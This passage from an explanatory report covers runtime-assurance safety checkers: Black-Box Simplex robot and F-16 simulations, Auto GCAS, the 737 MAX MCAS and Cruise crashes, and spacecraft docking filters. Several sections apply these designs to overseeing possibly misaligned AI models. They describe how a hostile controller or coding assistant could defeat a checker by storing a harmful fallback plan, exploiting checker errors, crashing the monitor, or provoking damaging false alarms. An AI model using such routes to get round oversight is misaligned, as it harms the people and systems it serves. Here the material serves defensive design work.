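The successful run with twelve robots may have been lucky. Sheikhi and her co-authors later ran repeated simulations of 200 steps, and with twelve robots, an average of only 8% arrived. That share varied between runs about as much as the average allows, which suggests that in each run either nearly all the robots arrived or nearly none did. With more robots, none arrived. The fallback kept pushing them out of the circle, and the advanced controller kept bringing them back when it regained control.

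A conflict between two robots made all of them switch to the stored plan, which was part of the problem. Sheikhi and colleagues introduced *command blending* to address this. When a new plan fails the check, the decision module replaces one robot's part of it with that robot's part of the stored plan and checks the result. If the blend fails too, the module also replaces another robot's part. In the worst case, it ends up with the whole stored plan, which is known to be safe.

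| Robots | Share that arrived, all switching together | Share that arrived, with blending |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 42% | 100% |
| 12 | 8% | 99% |
| 13 | 0% | 94% |
| 14 | 0% | 88% |
| 15 | 0% | 80% |
| 16 | 0% | 59% |

Blending is close to correction, since it keeps as much of the proposal as it can. It requires more checks, and it does not suit tasks that the robots must either all complete or all abandon. Many software changes, such as a move between databases, must also be completed in full or not made at all.

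### F-16s on a collision course

The second case study simulates F-16 fighter aircraft in detail, with 16 variables for each. The aircraft start around a large circle and fly towards the centre at 807 feet per second. The advanced controller keeps each one flying straight, so they would all collide. The fallback is a set of neural networks derived from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The networks are a lossy compression of a table of hundreds of gigabytes. Most analysis of the system has involved only two aircraft. The starting plan is for every aircraft to fly in clockwise circles forever.

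With three aircraft, the networks alone let two of them come within 175 feet of each other, and anything under 500 feet counts as a near collision. Black-Box Simplex, with the minimum separation set at 1,500 feet, kept them at least 1,602 feet apart. With fifteen aircraft, the networks alone led to a collision. Under Black-Box Simplex, the aircraft flew something like a roundabout, which nobody had programmed, and stayed at least 1,500.5 feet apart.

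Four aircraft stayed safe under both the networks and Black-Box Simplex, but the networks kept them at least 5,342 feet apart and sent them on wide detours. Under Black-Box Simplex, they passed within 1,600 feet and stayed much closer to their intended paths. The decision module intervenes late because it lets the advanced controller continue as long as a safe way out exists. The separation limit is also easy to change. In a test with seven aircraft, the team lowered it from 1,500 feet to 1,000 and then to 500, with no collisions at any setting. The same change to the original system would have required recomputing the table and retraining the networks.

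Computing time is a bigger constraint for the aircraft than for the robots. The laptop simulated one aircraft about 55 times faster than real time. If a single processor simulated fifteen aircraft in turn, the speed would fall to 3.7 times real time, enough to simulate about seven seconds of flight in each two-second cycle. Longer plans would need more processors or faster code.

### Against a hostile controller

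The safety theorem covers every possible output, so it holds even if the advanced controller and the fallback are both hostile and work together. Repeated attempts do not help them either, because a correct decision module never misses an unsafe output.

The untrusted controllers can still make the machine useless by proposing nothing acceptable. They can also choose which safe plan is stored. In ordinary Simplex, a proven controller supplies the replacement, but here an untrusted one writes it, and the decision module checks it only against the listed constraints. Suppose a hostile fallback controller keeps writing plans that land a delivery drone gently in a thief's garden. Once one of these plans is stored, the advanced controller only has to propose something unacceptable, and the drone will land there. The engineers could prevent this by adding a constraint on landing sites, but only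 if they anticipated the attack.

The theorem also assumes that the decision module is never wrong. If the module approves even one unsafe plan, that plan can be stored, and the next rejection then makes the machine carry out more of it. Checkers for language models do miss things. If a coding assistant wrote both a change and the script for undoing it, and the checker approved a harmful script, the system would run that script when the checker next rejected something. This reasoning extends a result about machines to language models, but it suggests that a stored plan for an AI model should come from a trusted source.

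A decision module can be correct only if its model of the machine is correct. The F-16 study simulated a single future for each plan, without wind or sensor errors, so the guarantee covers only the simulated aircraft. To allow for disturbances, the decision module would need reachability analysis, which Mehmood and his co-authors consider intractable at present for large nonlinear systems. A hostile controller could search for errors in the model that an accidental fault would hit only by chance. *RSimplex* (Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha, 2018) addresses part of this problem with a monitor that tracks uncertainty about the machine's behaviour. Either the monitor's readings or the usual test of whether the machine is near its limits can trigger a switch to the fallback.

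Finally, the decision module has to keep running. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the original Simplex protects only against faults in the advanced controller. An operating-system fault that crashes the fallback or the decision module removes that protection, and a hostile program with administrator rights could cause such a crash deliberately. Black-Box Simplex can tolerate a crash of the fallback, but not the loss of the decision module or its stored plan. The sensors and the low-level software that carries out the commands must also be trustworthy.

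### Designs for compromised controllers

Several earlier designs assume that an attacker may control the main computer. *S3A* (Mohan, Bak and colleagues, 2012) was a response to Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged industrial motors by reprogramming their controllers. In one case it drove a motor at 1,410 Hz, then 2 Hz, then 1,604 Hz, when the normal range was 807 to 1,210 Hz. The paper's Secure System Simplex Architecture puts the decision module and a proven fallback on a separate chip that the main computer cannot reprogram. Even an attacker with administrator rights can then reach the motor or other machine only through the decision module.

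The chip also times the advanced controller. Control programs are simple and take almost the same time in every cycle, so extra code causes a detectable delay. In a test with an inverted pendulum, the chip accepted running times between 4.6 and 5.7 microseconds, and the fallback took over outside that range. Even the shortest piece of added code triggered the fallback. When the team instead used the motor to knock the pendulum over as fast as possible, a decision module that monitored only the pendulum took 100 milliseconds to detect the problem.

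Timing works as an alarm because engineers know how long the clean program takes. It would not expose a program that was hostile from the start, since the engineers would have timed the hostile version. A misaligned AI model seems to pose the same problem, because there is no clean copy to compare it with. Mohan and colleagues also warn that Simplex protects only against dangers that its designers have listed. If the decision module did not monitor the motor's frequency, Stuxnet's commands would still get through.

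*Sandboxing* is a related approach for software that is too complex or costly to verify, or that outside contractors wrote without a formal model. *Sandboxing controllers for cyber-physical systems* (Bak, Manamcheri and colleagues, 2011) proposed it as an alternative to verifying the whole system. In a later version, *Sandboxing Controllers for Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems* (2021), a supervisor oversees the unverified controller, with no second controller designed for the same task. This version also extends the approach to machines subject to random disturbances.

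Another design works without detecting the attack. In *Restart-Based Security Mechanisms for Safety-Critical Embedded Systems* (2017), a simple isolated timer repeatedly restarts the computer. For a short time after each restart, only trusted code runs. This code calculates how long the machine would stay safe even with an attacker in full control, and sets the timer to restart the computer before that time is up. *Securing Real-Time Internet-of-Things* (2017) gives the example of a drone that an attacker steers towards a forbidden zone. The timer restarts the computer before the drone gets there, and a safety controller flies the drone back before the ordinary software regains control.

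If the car were 100 m from the wall, for example, an attacker who accelerated at 2 m/s² could have about 1.9 seconds, less the time the restart takes, before full braking came too late. The method relies on momentum, which keeps a heavy machine from getting into danger instantly. Software has no such delay, so an AI agent with access to a company's systems could delete a backup or send out a password in a fraction of a second, and a later restart would not undo it.

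## Automatic ground-collision avoidance in fighter aircraft

Engineers tested most of the designs above in simulation or on laboratory machines, but the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) has flown on the US Air Force's F-16 fighters since 2014. Here the untrusted policy is a human pilot. When the aircraft is about to hit the ground, Auto GCAS takes control, rolls the wings level, pulls up, and returns control to the pilot.

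Automatic ground-collision avoidance is meant to prevent pilots from flying working aircraft into the ground. The pilot may have passed out in a hard turn, lost track of which way is up, or concentrated too long on a target. Fabara (2012) counts 34 F-16 crashes into terrain between 1992 and 2004, with 24 deaths.

Blocking would not help in these cases, because an unconscious pilot gives no command to block and the aircraft keeps descending. Warnings, which still rely on the pilot to recover the aircraft, have not helped much either. Suplisson (2015), in *Optimal Recovery Trajectories for Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance Systems (Auto GCAS)*, notes that the rate of such crashes among US military fighters had shown no statistically significant change in 40 years, despite better training and several warning systems.

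Hobbs and colleagues describe an incident over Arizona in May 2016. A student pilot passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g (nine times the force of gravity), and his F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. A recorded voice called out "altitude" and then "pull up", and his instructor radioed three times for him to recover. Auto GCAS took over at about the time of the third call and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, the student came round during the manoeuvre and pulled harder himself. (Lockheed Martin developed the system with NASA and the Air Force Research Laboratory.)

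### Comparing the recovery path with the ground

The system repeats the following steps throughout the flight:

1. It takes the aircraft's position from satellite navigation and looks up the height of the surrounding ground in a stored digital map.
2. It predicts the path the aircraft would follow if the recovery manoeuvre began now.
3. It compares that path with the profile of the terrain, plus a safety buffer.
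4. If the path clears the terrain and the buffer, the pilot keeps control. If the path touches them, the autopilot rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up at 5 g, or less at low speeds.
5. Once the aircraft is on course to clear the terrain, the autopilot stops the manoeuvre and the pilot has control again.

Step 2 predicts the aircraft's path during the recovery, not along the pilot's current course. A pilot can therefore dive straight at a mountainside as long as a pull-up would still clear it. In the terms used for Simplex, the system tests whether the aircraft is still in a recoverable state.

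The computer only has to simulate one manoeuvre from the aircraft's present state, so nobody has to work out the recoverable states for every piece of ground in advance. Hobbs and colleagues point out that safety then depends on the accuracy of the forecast, which tends to fall over longer periods. A fighter's recovery is short, which helps keep the forecast accurate.

The return rule is latched, but it does not check whether the pilot is conscious. If he is still unconscious and the aircraft descends again, the system presumably has to repeat the recovery.

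### Three requirements, with collisions last

The designers' first requirement was to do no harm, their second was not to interfere, and their third was to prevent collisions, even though that is the system's purpose. This order explains when the system acts.

"Do no harm" determines when the system must not act. A recovery based on a faulty reading could cause a crash. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a failed navigation unit leading the system to roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. Auto GCAS therefore monitors its own inputs and does not start a recovery if a subsystem it relies on has failed. It also does not activate during aerial refuelling, at very low speeds, or when the nose points too steeply into the airflow for a safe pull-up. The designers accepted that the system would fail to prevent some collisions in these conditions in order to avoid harmful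 recoveries.

The "do not interfere" requirement determines how early the system may act. Earlier systems failed largely because they did not meet it. Huffman, Skoog and colleagues (1998) report that so many ground-collision warnings were unnecessary that pilots quickly learned to ignore them or switched the systems off. An unnecessary recovery is more disruptive than an unnecessary warning, and the FAA VAIL Project notes that repeated unnecessary recoveries could endanger a pilot by distracting or disorienting them. Auto GCAS also has to stay inactive during landings, when the pilot is flying towards the ground intentionally.

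"Prevent collisions" determines the latest moment, when the recovery would only just clear the ground. The system has to act between these two moments.

### A margin of 1.5 seconds

To find the earliest acceptable moment, engineers defined *time available* as the time left before the standard recovery would no longer save the aircraft. If the recovery began at zero, the aircraft would just scrape the ground. They then had to find out how much of this time pilots leave themselves when they can see the danger.

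Suplisson describes flight tests between January and October 1997 that measured how late an automatic recovery must start for pilots not to consider it a nuisance. (Hobbs and colleagues date the study to 1995.) Test pilots flew towards the ground and pressed a button that started a recovery identical to the one Auto GCAS uses, so that differences in flying skill would not affect the results. They let the aircraft get lower on each run for as long as they felt comfortable, and rated their anxiety each time. The threshold was 1.5 seconds. Engineers count a recovery as a nuisance if it starts with more time than that remaining, because an alert pilot might still have been about to pull up.

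A rough calculation shows how small this margin is. Suppose an F-16 is diving at 45° and 400 knots, or 675 feet per second, with its wings already level. If it pulls n times the force of gravity at a constant speed V, the height it loses before levelling out from a dive angle γ is

(V²/g) × ln[(n − cos γ)/(n − 1)],

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. At 5 g this comes to about 1,000 feet. During the dive the aircraft loses 477 feet every second, so 1.5 seconds is worth about 716 feet. Over flat ground, the system should therefore take over somewhere between 1,716 and 1,000 feet. In practice both figures are higher, because the aircraft needs time to roll upright and to build up to 5 g. Each second it spends rolling costs up to another 477 feet.

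If the system acted five seconds before the last moment instead, it would take over at about 3,400 feet. It would then interrupt every run of a practice attack that ends with a pull-up at 2,500 feet, whereas a system that waits until the last moment lets the pilot complete them. Most dives that look dangerous at 3,400 feet end safely because the pilot pulls up, so waiting removes nearly all the false alarms.

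Because the system waits to intervene, its prediction has to be right. In this example, a map that showed a ridge 700 feet too low would use up almost the entire margin, and so would a delay of a second and a half. The safety buffer has to be thick enough to absorb such errors but thin enough to keep the trigger inside the 1.5 seconds. Pilots can choose between a normal mode, with a buffer that suits most flying, and a second mode that shrinks the buffer for very low flight but gives less protection.

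A system with several recovery manoeuvres can wait even longer before intervening. Hobbs and colleagues describe designs that predict three or more escape paths and act only when the last of them is about to become unusable. A pilot heading for a mountain might keep control after it is too late to climb over it, because the aircraft could still turn away. The delivery robot with two fallbacks gained some freedom in the same way.

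### Flight tests and saves

The main test programme for the current system ended in autumn 2010. Air Combat Command reports 103 flights and 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure. Air & Space Forces Magazine puts the flying time at 141 hours, or roughly one recovery every five minutes, so the crews were clearly triggering the system on purpose. If those recoveries had been a random sample, they would show with 95% confidence that fewer than about 0.2% of recoveries fail. The testers chose the situations, so the sample was not random, but the record is still strong. Suplisson writes that the tests also found no nuisance recoveries, by the 1.5-second standard.

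Tests of the production version finished in March 2013. The Air Force began installing it in September 2014, and within four months it had saved two pilots.

The most recent public count is 12 F-16s and at least 13 pilots saved. Tal Galaor, who heads Lockheed Martin's Israeli division, gave these figures when she announced that Israel would fit the system to its own F-16s, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026). The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 11 aircraft and 12 pilots, but that page is undated and may be older.

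These numbers are close to what the Pentagon expected. A 2006 business case, which Suplisson summarises, predicted that the system would save 17 F-16s and 11 pilots between 2011 and 2025, or a little over one aircraft a year. The actual rate since 2014 has been about one a year. The match is approximate because the prediction assumed an earlier start and not every F-16 has the system.

Counting saves requires some judgement about what the pilot would have done without the system. The judgement is easy when the pilot was unconscious, as in two incidents over Nevada in 2020, but harder in other cases. Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska* reports on three incidents involving the F-22, a different fighter with its own version of the system. The Air Force Safety Center counts all three as saves, while Lockheed Martin counts only one.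 A count of saves also omits the crashes that the system failed to prevent, so nobody can calculate a miss rate from it.

The Air Force Research Laboratory estimates that Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of F-16 deaths from flying into terrain. Some of the other 2% probably occur in conditions where the system stays inactive. In December 2014, for example, an F-16 pilot died after becoming disoriented on a landing approach. Auto GCAS is designed not to act during landings, so it might not have saved him.

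### What made pilots trust it

Pilots can switch Auto GCAS off, so it can save only those who leave it on. According to Service to America Medals, many pilots resisted it at first because they did not want to give up control and expected nuisance alerts. The first save, a few weeks after installation, changed a lot of minds.

In the research reviewed by Hobbs and colleagues, the test pilots trusted the system more because they had an off switch and knew that the system was 98% reliable. They also liked the recovery manoeuvre because it was the one they had been trained to fly. A pilot who wakes up halfway through a recovery needs to recognise what the aircraft is doing, even though an optimised path might have cleared the ground by more.

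That trust was fragile, and one pilot told researchers that a single false recovery would probably lead pilots to turn the system off. If so, the ranking of the requirements makes sense even for someone who cares only about preventing crashes, because one false recovery could leave later flights with no protection. However, test pilots are not typical users. They knew the system far better than the squadrons that received it, and they saw it work many times before they had to rely on it.

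### Why replacement works so well here

Auto GCAS has to prevent only one kind of accident, and the physics of that accident is well understood. The terrain is fixed, maps show its height, and engineers know how an F-16 responds to a 5 g pull. The checker can therefore predict a collision directly instead of inferring the danger from indirect signs.

One fallback also suits nearly every emergency, because a fighter climbs so well that pulling up is almost always a good response. Suplisson explains that the F-16's single manoeuvre does not suit a transport or tanker, which might have to start climbing miles before a mountain, when turning away would be easier. A related system for avoiding collisions between aircraft considers nine manoeuvres, because the best escape depends on where the other aircraft is going. A single fallback is even less suitable for rejected changes to a company's software,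 because no one replacement would work for most of the tasks.

The fallback is also cheap. It takes over for a matter of seconds, after which the pilot can carry on with the mission.

Finally, the pilot is not trying to defeat the system, so the designers could tell pilots exactly how it works, announce each recovery in the cockpit, and let pilots interrupt it. Leaking this information to pilots does no harm, and a pilot who meant to crash could turn the system off anyway.

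The same goes for the decision to stay inactive when a sensor fails. Leaving the pilot in control when the checker has lost its data is reasonable because he wants to live. If an AI model may be misaligned, the safer default would probably be to deny it control, because a hostile model that gained control whenever the checker failed would have a reason to make the checker fail.

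## Two automatic overrides that caused harm

Auto GCAS stays inactive if a sensor it depends on has failed. The Boeing 737 MAX had an automatic system without that safeguard. In 2018 and 2019, this system repeatedly pushed down the noses of two airliners in response to false readings from a single sensor on each. Both crashed, killing 346 people in total. In San Francisco in 2023, a driverless Cruise taxi hit a pedestrian and stopped, then dragged her along the road while pulling over.

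Both overrides took an action instead of blocking one, so a false alarm or a badly chosen action could have worse consequences than lost work.

### One faulty sensor on the 737 MAX

The 737 MAX has larger engines than its predecessor, mounted higher and farther forward. According to the US aviation regulator (FAA, 2020), these engines make the control column feel lighter than the rules allow in a few unusual situations, such as close to a stall. Boeing compensated with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When the *angle of attack*, the angle at which the wings meet the air, rises above a threshold, MCAS tilts the horizontal stabiliser (the small wing at the tail) to push the nose down. The pilot then has to pull harder, so the column feels heavier. MCAS works only when a pilot is flying by hand with the flaps up.

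Each command moved the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees at low speeds. The stabiliser moved at 0.27 degrees per second, so a full command took about nine seconds. Pilots could reverse the movement with electric switches on the control wheel, or shut down the stabiliser's motor.

The aircraft carried two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS relied on only one. On Lion Air Flight 610, on 29 October 2018, that sensor was a replacement that had been miscalibrated during an earlier repair. It falsely indicated a high angle of attack, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. The aircraft crashed shortly after taking off from Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. Less than five months later, MCAS did the same on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, and 157 people died. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that an object, most likely a bird, had knocked the vane off that aircraft's sensor.

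### Each correction led to another command

Pilots could probably have managed a single false command, but MCAS was so dangerous because it could repeat the command. When a pilot used the switches to bring the nose back up, even briefly, and then released them, the software reset. If the sensor still gave a high reading five seconds later, MCAS issued another command.

MCAS also moved the stabiliser by a set amount each time, regardless of where it already was. Suppose each command moved it 2.5 degrees and the pilot reversed only 1.5 degrees of that. After five rounds, the stabiliser would be 5 degrees out of place. Pilots normally raise the nose by pulling on the column, which moves the elevator, a hinged surface at the back of the stabiliser. But if the stabiliser is far enough out of place, even full elevator cannot compensate.

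Repeated switching is safe in Simplex because the fallback has been proven safe, but nobody had proved anything similar about MCAS. Rechecking before each command did not help, because every check used the same broken sensor.

### Pilots as the last safeguard

Boeing's safety case relied on the crew to deal with a malfunction. AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* explains that Boeing followed FAA guidance in assuming that pilots would respond to a change in flight conditions within three seconds. The Lion Air pilots took longer. Indonesia's final report found that, given the repeated activations, the assumptions about crew response were incorrect and inconsistent with rating the failure as "major", two levels below "catastrophic".

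The flight just before the Lion Air crash gave some evidence that crews could cope. The same aircraft had the same problem, and its crew shut down the stabiliser motor and landed at their planned destination. After the crash, the FAA concluded that an average crew with no prior warning could work out what was wrong and deal with it, although only one of the two crews had done so.

The crews also lacked useful information. A warning that the two sensors disagreed worked only if the airline had chosen an optional display. AP's *Lion Air crash report points to Boeing, pilots, maintenance* adds that nobody had told the Lion Air pilots how to respond quickly to an MCAS malfunction. Keeping a checker's workings secret may make sense when the policy is hostile, but it is dangerous when the policy is a pilot who may have to save the aircraft if the checker malfunctions.

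However, information alone did not prevent the second crash. After the first, the FAA ordered crews to use a revised emergency procedure, and according to the NTSB, Boeing sent information about MCAS to all operators four months before the second. The FAA later required that safety after any foreseeable stabiliser failure not depend on how quickly the crew carries out a procedure.

Investigators disagree about how much of the blame belongs to the crews. Ethiopia's final report blamed only Boeing, and AviationPros' *Final Report on Boeing 737 Max Crash Sparks Dispute Over Pilot Error* (2023) describes strong objections from American and French investigators. According to Molloy's *Lion Air Flight 610* (2019), Indonesia's report on that crash lists nine contributing factors. The override's design was a cause of both crashes, but not the only one.

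### How Boeing changed MCAS

Boeing made three main changes to the software:

- **A second sensor.** The software now compares both sensors. If they differ by more than 5.5 degrees for a set time, it turns MCAS off for the rest of the flight.
- **No repeats.** MCAS can issue only one command each time the angle of attack becomes too high. It resets when the angle has fallen well below the threshold, and no longer when the pilot releases the switches.
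- **A limit on total movement.** If the stabiliser has moved too far from its position at the first activation, the software turns MCAS off. The limit leaves the pilots enough control to keep the aircraft level with the column alone.

The 5.5-degree threshold is a compromise. The sensors are on opposite sides of the fuselage, so their readings can differ even when both work. A smaller threshold would therefore turn MCAS off unnecessarily, while a larger one would let more false readings through. With only two sensors, the software also cannot identify which one is wrong, so it has to stop using both.

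The limit on movement means the pilots can still recover the aircraft when the trigger is wrong. If the computer detects an electrical fault in one sensor, MCAS keeps running on the other. If the second sensor then fails too, MCAS can still issue one false command, but the FAA considers this extremely improbable.

### The Cruise crash

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a pedestrian crossed a San Francisco street against the signal and stopped in front of a Nissan with a human driver. The Nissan hit her and threw her into the path of an empty Cruise car in the next lane. Exponent, an engineering consultancy, reconstructed the crash in an analysis that Cruise (2024) released. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines Exponent's timeline with one from a law firm's investigation.

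| Seconds from the Cruise car's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the pedestrian at about 22 mph |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane |
| −0.25 | The Cruise car's software sends a command to brake |
| 0 | The car hits her at 18.6 mph |
| 1.78 | The car stops with her underneath |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over |
| Within 5 | Remote staff connect to the car |
| 5.8 | A wheel-speed fault triggers a stop |
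| 8.8 | The car stops for good |

The car dragged her about 20 feet, at up to 7.7 mph. Koopman argues that it could have avoided hitting her by braking as soon as she entered its lane. But the override began after the impact, when the software had to select the car's next action.

The software correctly detected a collision and treated anything other than a vehicle as a possible pedestrian. It chose a response based partly on where the impact had occurred. For a frontal collision, the car would have made an emergency stop and stayed where it was. The software instead classified the impact as a side collision, for which the response was to pull over into the outermost lane. Just before the impact, the pedestrian was so close to the car that only her raised leg, which was pointing towards the next lane, was in view of its laser sensors.

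The car was already in the outermost lane, but its map misplaced the lane's edge, so the software did not treat the car's position as a suitable place to stop. If the software had correctly identified either the impact or the lane, the car would probably have stayed still.

A different safeguard ended the manoeuvre, more or less by accident. The pedestrian's legs caused one wheel to turn at a different speed from the others. The software registered this as a fault and stopped the car, still without detecting that anyone was trapped. According to Koopman, the car might otherwise have continued for up to 100 feet.

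### Why the car was programmed to pull over

A car that stops in traffic can cause another collision or block an ambulance. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) describes the manoeuvre as a way to reduce safety risks and disruption after a collision, and says the car will in many cases pull over. The industry calls the intended result a "minimal risk condition". Koopman points out that the term means only a stable, stopped state, which may not be the least risky available.

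Public pressure may have contributed too. Smart Cities Dive reports that people complained about stranded Cruise cars almost from the start of service in summer 2022, and that the cars were also accused of interfering with emergency vehicles. Koopman suggests that this criticism could have encouraged designers to get cars out of the way quickly, although he has no direct evidence that it did.

Cruise recalled the software on 950 cars and changed how they detected collisions. It reported that the car would have remained stationary with the update. Cruise estimated that the original fault could lead to a collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven just over five million miles, so the expected number of such collisions was between 0.05 and 0.5. A fault this rare could easily have escaped ordinary road testing. Cruise had gone out of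 business by the time NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, closed its investigation (*ODI Resume*, 2025), so there is no long record of how the update performed.

### A false trigger and an unsuitable recovery

MCAS activated on the 737 MAX even though the angle of attack was not dangerously high, so a better trigger would have prevented the harm. The Cruise car, however, had hit someone and did need to respond. Even a perfect collision detector would have left its software with the same choice between staying still and pulling over.

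The two cases are not completely distinct, because the Cruise software also relied on wrong information when it chose the manoeuvre, but its error came at a later step. A checker with more than one fallback has to decide which one to use, as well as when to use it. A second fallback gave the delivery robot's main controller more freedom, but in the Cruise case the additional option made a harmful choice possible.

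One remedy is to check the replacement as strictly as the original output, as Black-Box Simplex does. Koopman proposes that a car should not move after a collision until the positions of all nearby pedestrians and cyclists are known, including anyone who may be underneath it. The Cruise car would have failed this test because it had recently been tracking a pedestrian a few feet away and had since lost track of her.

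### Would a block have been safer?

Leaving the pilots' trim alone would have been safer on both 737 flights. The benefit of MCAS on any single flight was also fairly small. The FAA and Boeing tested the aircraft with and without MCAS, and the aircraft's basic stall behaviour met the rules either way. Without MCAS, the control column is lighter to pull than the rules allow, so a pilot who pulls too hard has less warning. But that is much less dangerous than doing nothing when an F-16 pilot is unconscious, which means a crash.

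Blocking MCAS after it had acted was less effective. Shutting down the motor stopped further commands but left the stabiliser out of place, so the pilots had to move it back by turning a wheel by hand, which takes more effort at high speed. A late block could still work, as it did on the flight before the Lion Air crash, but a later block left the pilots with more to correct.

For the Cruise car, the equivalent of a block was to stay still, which would clearly have been safer. Exponent's analysis for Cruise found that an alert human driver would have noticed an impact and not driven on without investigating. Staying still could be worse in other places, for example on a railway crossing or just past a blind bend on a fast road.

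Whether the car should move depends on how likely it is that someone is trapped under it. Suppose waiting in a city street for a minute has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a serious injury, and moving with someone under the car always causes one. If moving is otherwise harmless, the car should move only if the chance that someone is trapped is below 1 in 100,000. The chance could hardly be that low just after the car hit something it could not identify. If waiting had a 1 in 100 chance of causing a serious injury, as it might on a railway crossing, moving would be right much more often.

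The car could also have waited for a human to decide. It started moving a twentieth of a second after it stopped, and remote staff connected no more than about three seconds later. They could see and hear that it had hit someone. Koopman thinks a short wait for their help would have been justified even if it held up traffic. But waiting would not have guaranteed a good decision. Cruise's incident team at first rated the crash as minor, apparently because the remote staff had described it that way.

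### How far the comparison goes

Neither system was a runtime-assurance design with a verified fallback, so these accidents are not counterexamples to the proofs behind Simplex. The two systems also don't exactly match an untrusted policy with a separate checker. Boeing added MCAS to change how the aircraft handled, not because it distrusted pilots. In the Cruise car, the same automated driving system drove the car and chose the recovery, using many of the same sensors for both.

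These two cases also cannot show how often automatic overrides cause harm, because this section includes only overrides that did. NHTSA counted only five collisions between Cruise cars and pedestrians, too few to estimate how often pulling over helped or hurt.

No adversary was involved in either case. A hostile AI model could make an unsafe replacement a bigger problem by triggering it on purpose. Suppose the online shop's checker responds to any suspicious change by restoring the previous night's database. One false alarm would erase a day's orders. A hostile coding assistant could do the same damage without getting anything harmful past the checker, by proposing a change that the checker was sure to reject. If the checker only blocked the change, the orders would still be there.

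## Spacecraft docking with a backup controller or a corrected command

MCAS moved the stabiliser by a fixed amount, whatever the pilot was doing. A checker can instead change a proposed command only as much as the limits require. Researchers have tried both replacement and correction on spacecraft docking, so it is a useful test of whether correction works better.

One spacecraft, the deputy, approaches another, the chief, which does not manoeuvre. Dunlap, Hibbard and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing Run Time Assurance Approaches for Safe Spacecraft Docking*, give the deputy a speed limit that falls as it gets closer:

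v ≤ 0.2 + 0.0041r,

where v is its speed in metres per second and r its distance from the chief in metres. The limit is 4.3 m/s at 1 km, 0.61 m/s at 100 m and 0.2 m/s at contact. A second rule caps the speed along each axis at 10 m/s.

The 12 kg deputy's thrusters can push with up to 1 newton along each axis, so it can brake at up to 0.083 m/s². A deputy flying straight in at the speed limit needs much less braking than that, about 0.018 m/s² at 1 km. Dunlap and colleagues conclude that every state that obeys the rules is also recoverable. This makes docking easier to supervise than the car approaching a wall.

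### Four filters

Dunlap and colleagues compare four filters, which differ in how they respond to an unsafe command and in how they identify safe states.

A *switching* filter is the Simplex design. If u_des is the command that the main controller wants, u_b the fallback's command and u_act the command that the thrusters carry out, then

u_act = u_des if the predicted next state is safe, and u_b otherwise.

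An *optimising* filter corrects the command. It solves

minimise ‖u_des − u‖² subject to BC_i(x, u) ≥ 0 for every rule i,

and sends the resulting u to the thrusters. This is a quadratic program, a kind of problem that computers can solve quickly because the quantity to minimise is a squared distance and each constraint is linear in u.

BC stands for *barrier constraint*. Let h be the margin, which here is the speed limit minus the actual speed. The constraint is

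(rate of change of h) + α(h) ≥ 0,

where α(h) is zero when the margin is zero and grows with the margin. The margin may therefore shrink quickly while it is large, but only slowly when it is small, and it may not shrink at all once it reaches zero.

Suppose the deputy is 500 m from the chief and heading straight for it at 2 m/s. The limit there is 2.25 m/s, so the margin is 0.25 m/s. The main controller asks for full thrust towards the chief. If α(h) = 0.1h, and ignoring the small effects of orbital motion, the constraint allows an acceleration of at most

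0.1 × 0.254 − 0.0041 × 2 = 0.017 m/s²,

or about a fifth of full thrust. The optimising filter cuts the command to that level. A switching filter that checks once a second would pass the full-thrust command, pass it again a second later, and replace it the third time, when the next state would break the limit.

The engineer's choice of α determines how early the correction starts. With α(h) = h, the optimising filter would also have passed the first command unchanged. Hobbs and colleagues explain in their earlier tutorial that a correction has to begin well inside the safe region to be gentle, and that a later one is more abrupt.

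Both kinds of filter need a way to determine which states are safe. An *explicit* filter uses a formula that engineers worked out in advance. An *implicit* filter simulates the fallback from the current state and checks that the resulting path satisfies the rules. Dunlap and colleagues simulated five seconds ahead. Simulating further ahead extends the guarantee but takes more computing time.

### Computing times and recommendations

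The main controller in the simulations was aggressive and ignored the speed limit. The deputy started 9.85 km from the chief, and all four filters kept it within the rules.

| Filter | Average computing time | Behaviour near the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit switching | 1.00 | Holds the deputy at the limit |
| Explicit optimising | 3.25 | Steps in early and never touches the limit |
| Implicit switching | 11.31 | Switches rapidly back and forth |
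| Implicit optimising | 13.33 | Looks the same as explicit optimising |

The times are averages over 100 simulations, given as multiples of the fastest time. Simulating the fallback took the most time. Correction took more than three times as long as switching with an explicit safe set, but only 18% longer with an implicit one.

Dunlap and colleagues recommend an explicit filter wherever engineers can define the safe set in advance, although defining that set gets harder as the machine and its rules become more complex. They recommend switching when computing power is scarce or a simulation has to run faster than real time. For physical tests and real operations they prefer optimisation, because it interferes less with the main controller and handles several rules at once better.

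The explicit switching filter is not a clear example of replacement, because its fallback calculates the command that puts the deputy exactly on the limit, which is close to a correction. The implicit switching filter has a more independent fallback, which steers towards a closed coasting path around the chief. The rapid switching probably occurred because this fallback steers towards that path while the main controller steers towards the chief.

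Explicit optimisation is the only one of the four methods that needs no fallback in normal operation. In their tutorial, Hobbs and colleagues still advise keeping one in case an unexpected disturbance leaves the quadratic program without a solution.

### Plans A to D

A correction deals with one command at a time. If the main controller is broken, the filter may have to correct it every second for the rest of the mission. Dunlap and colleagues therefore place their filters within a series of increasingly drastic plans:

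- Plan A is the main controller, verified or not.
- Plan B is a filter that steps in when a command is unsafe and gives control back as soon as the danger has passed. All four docking filters belong here.
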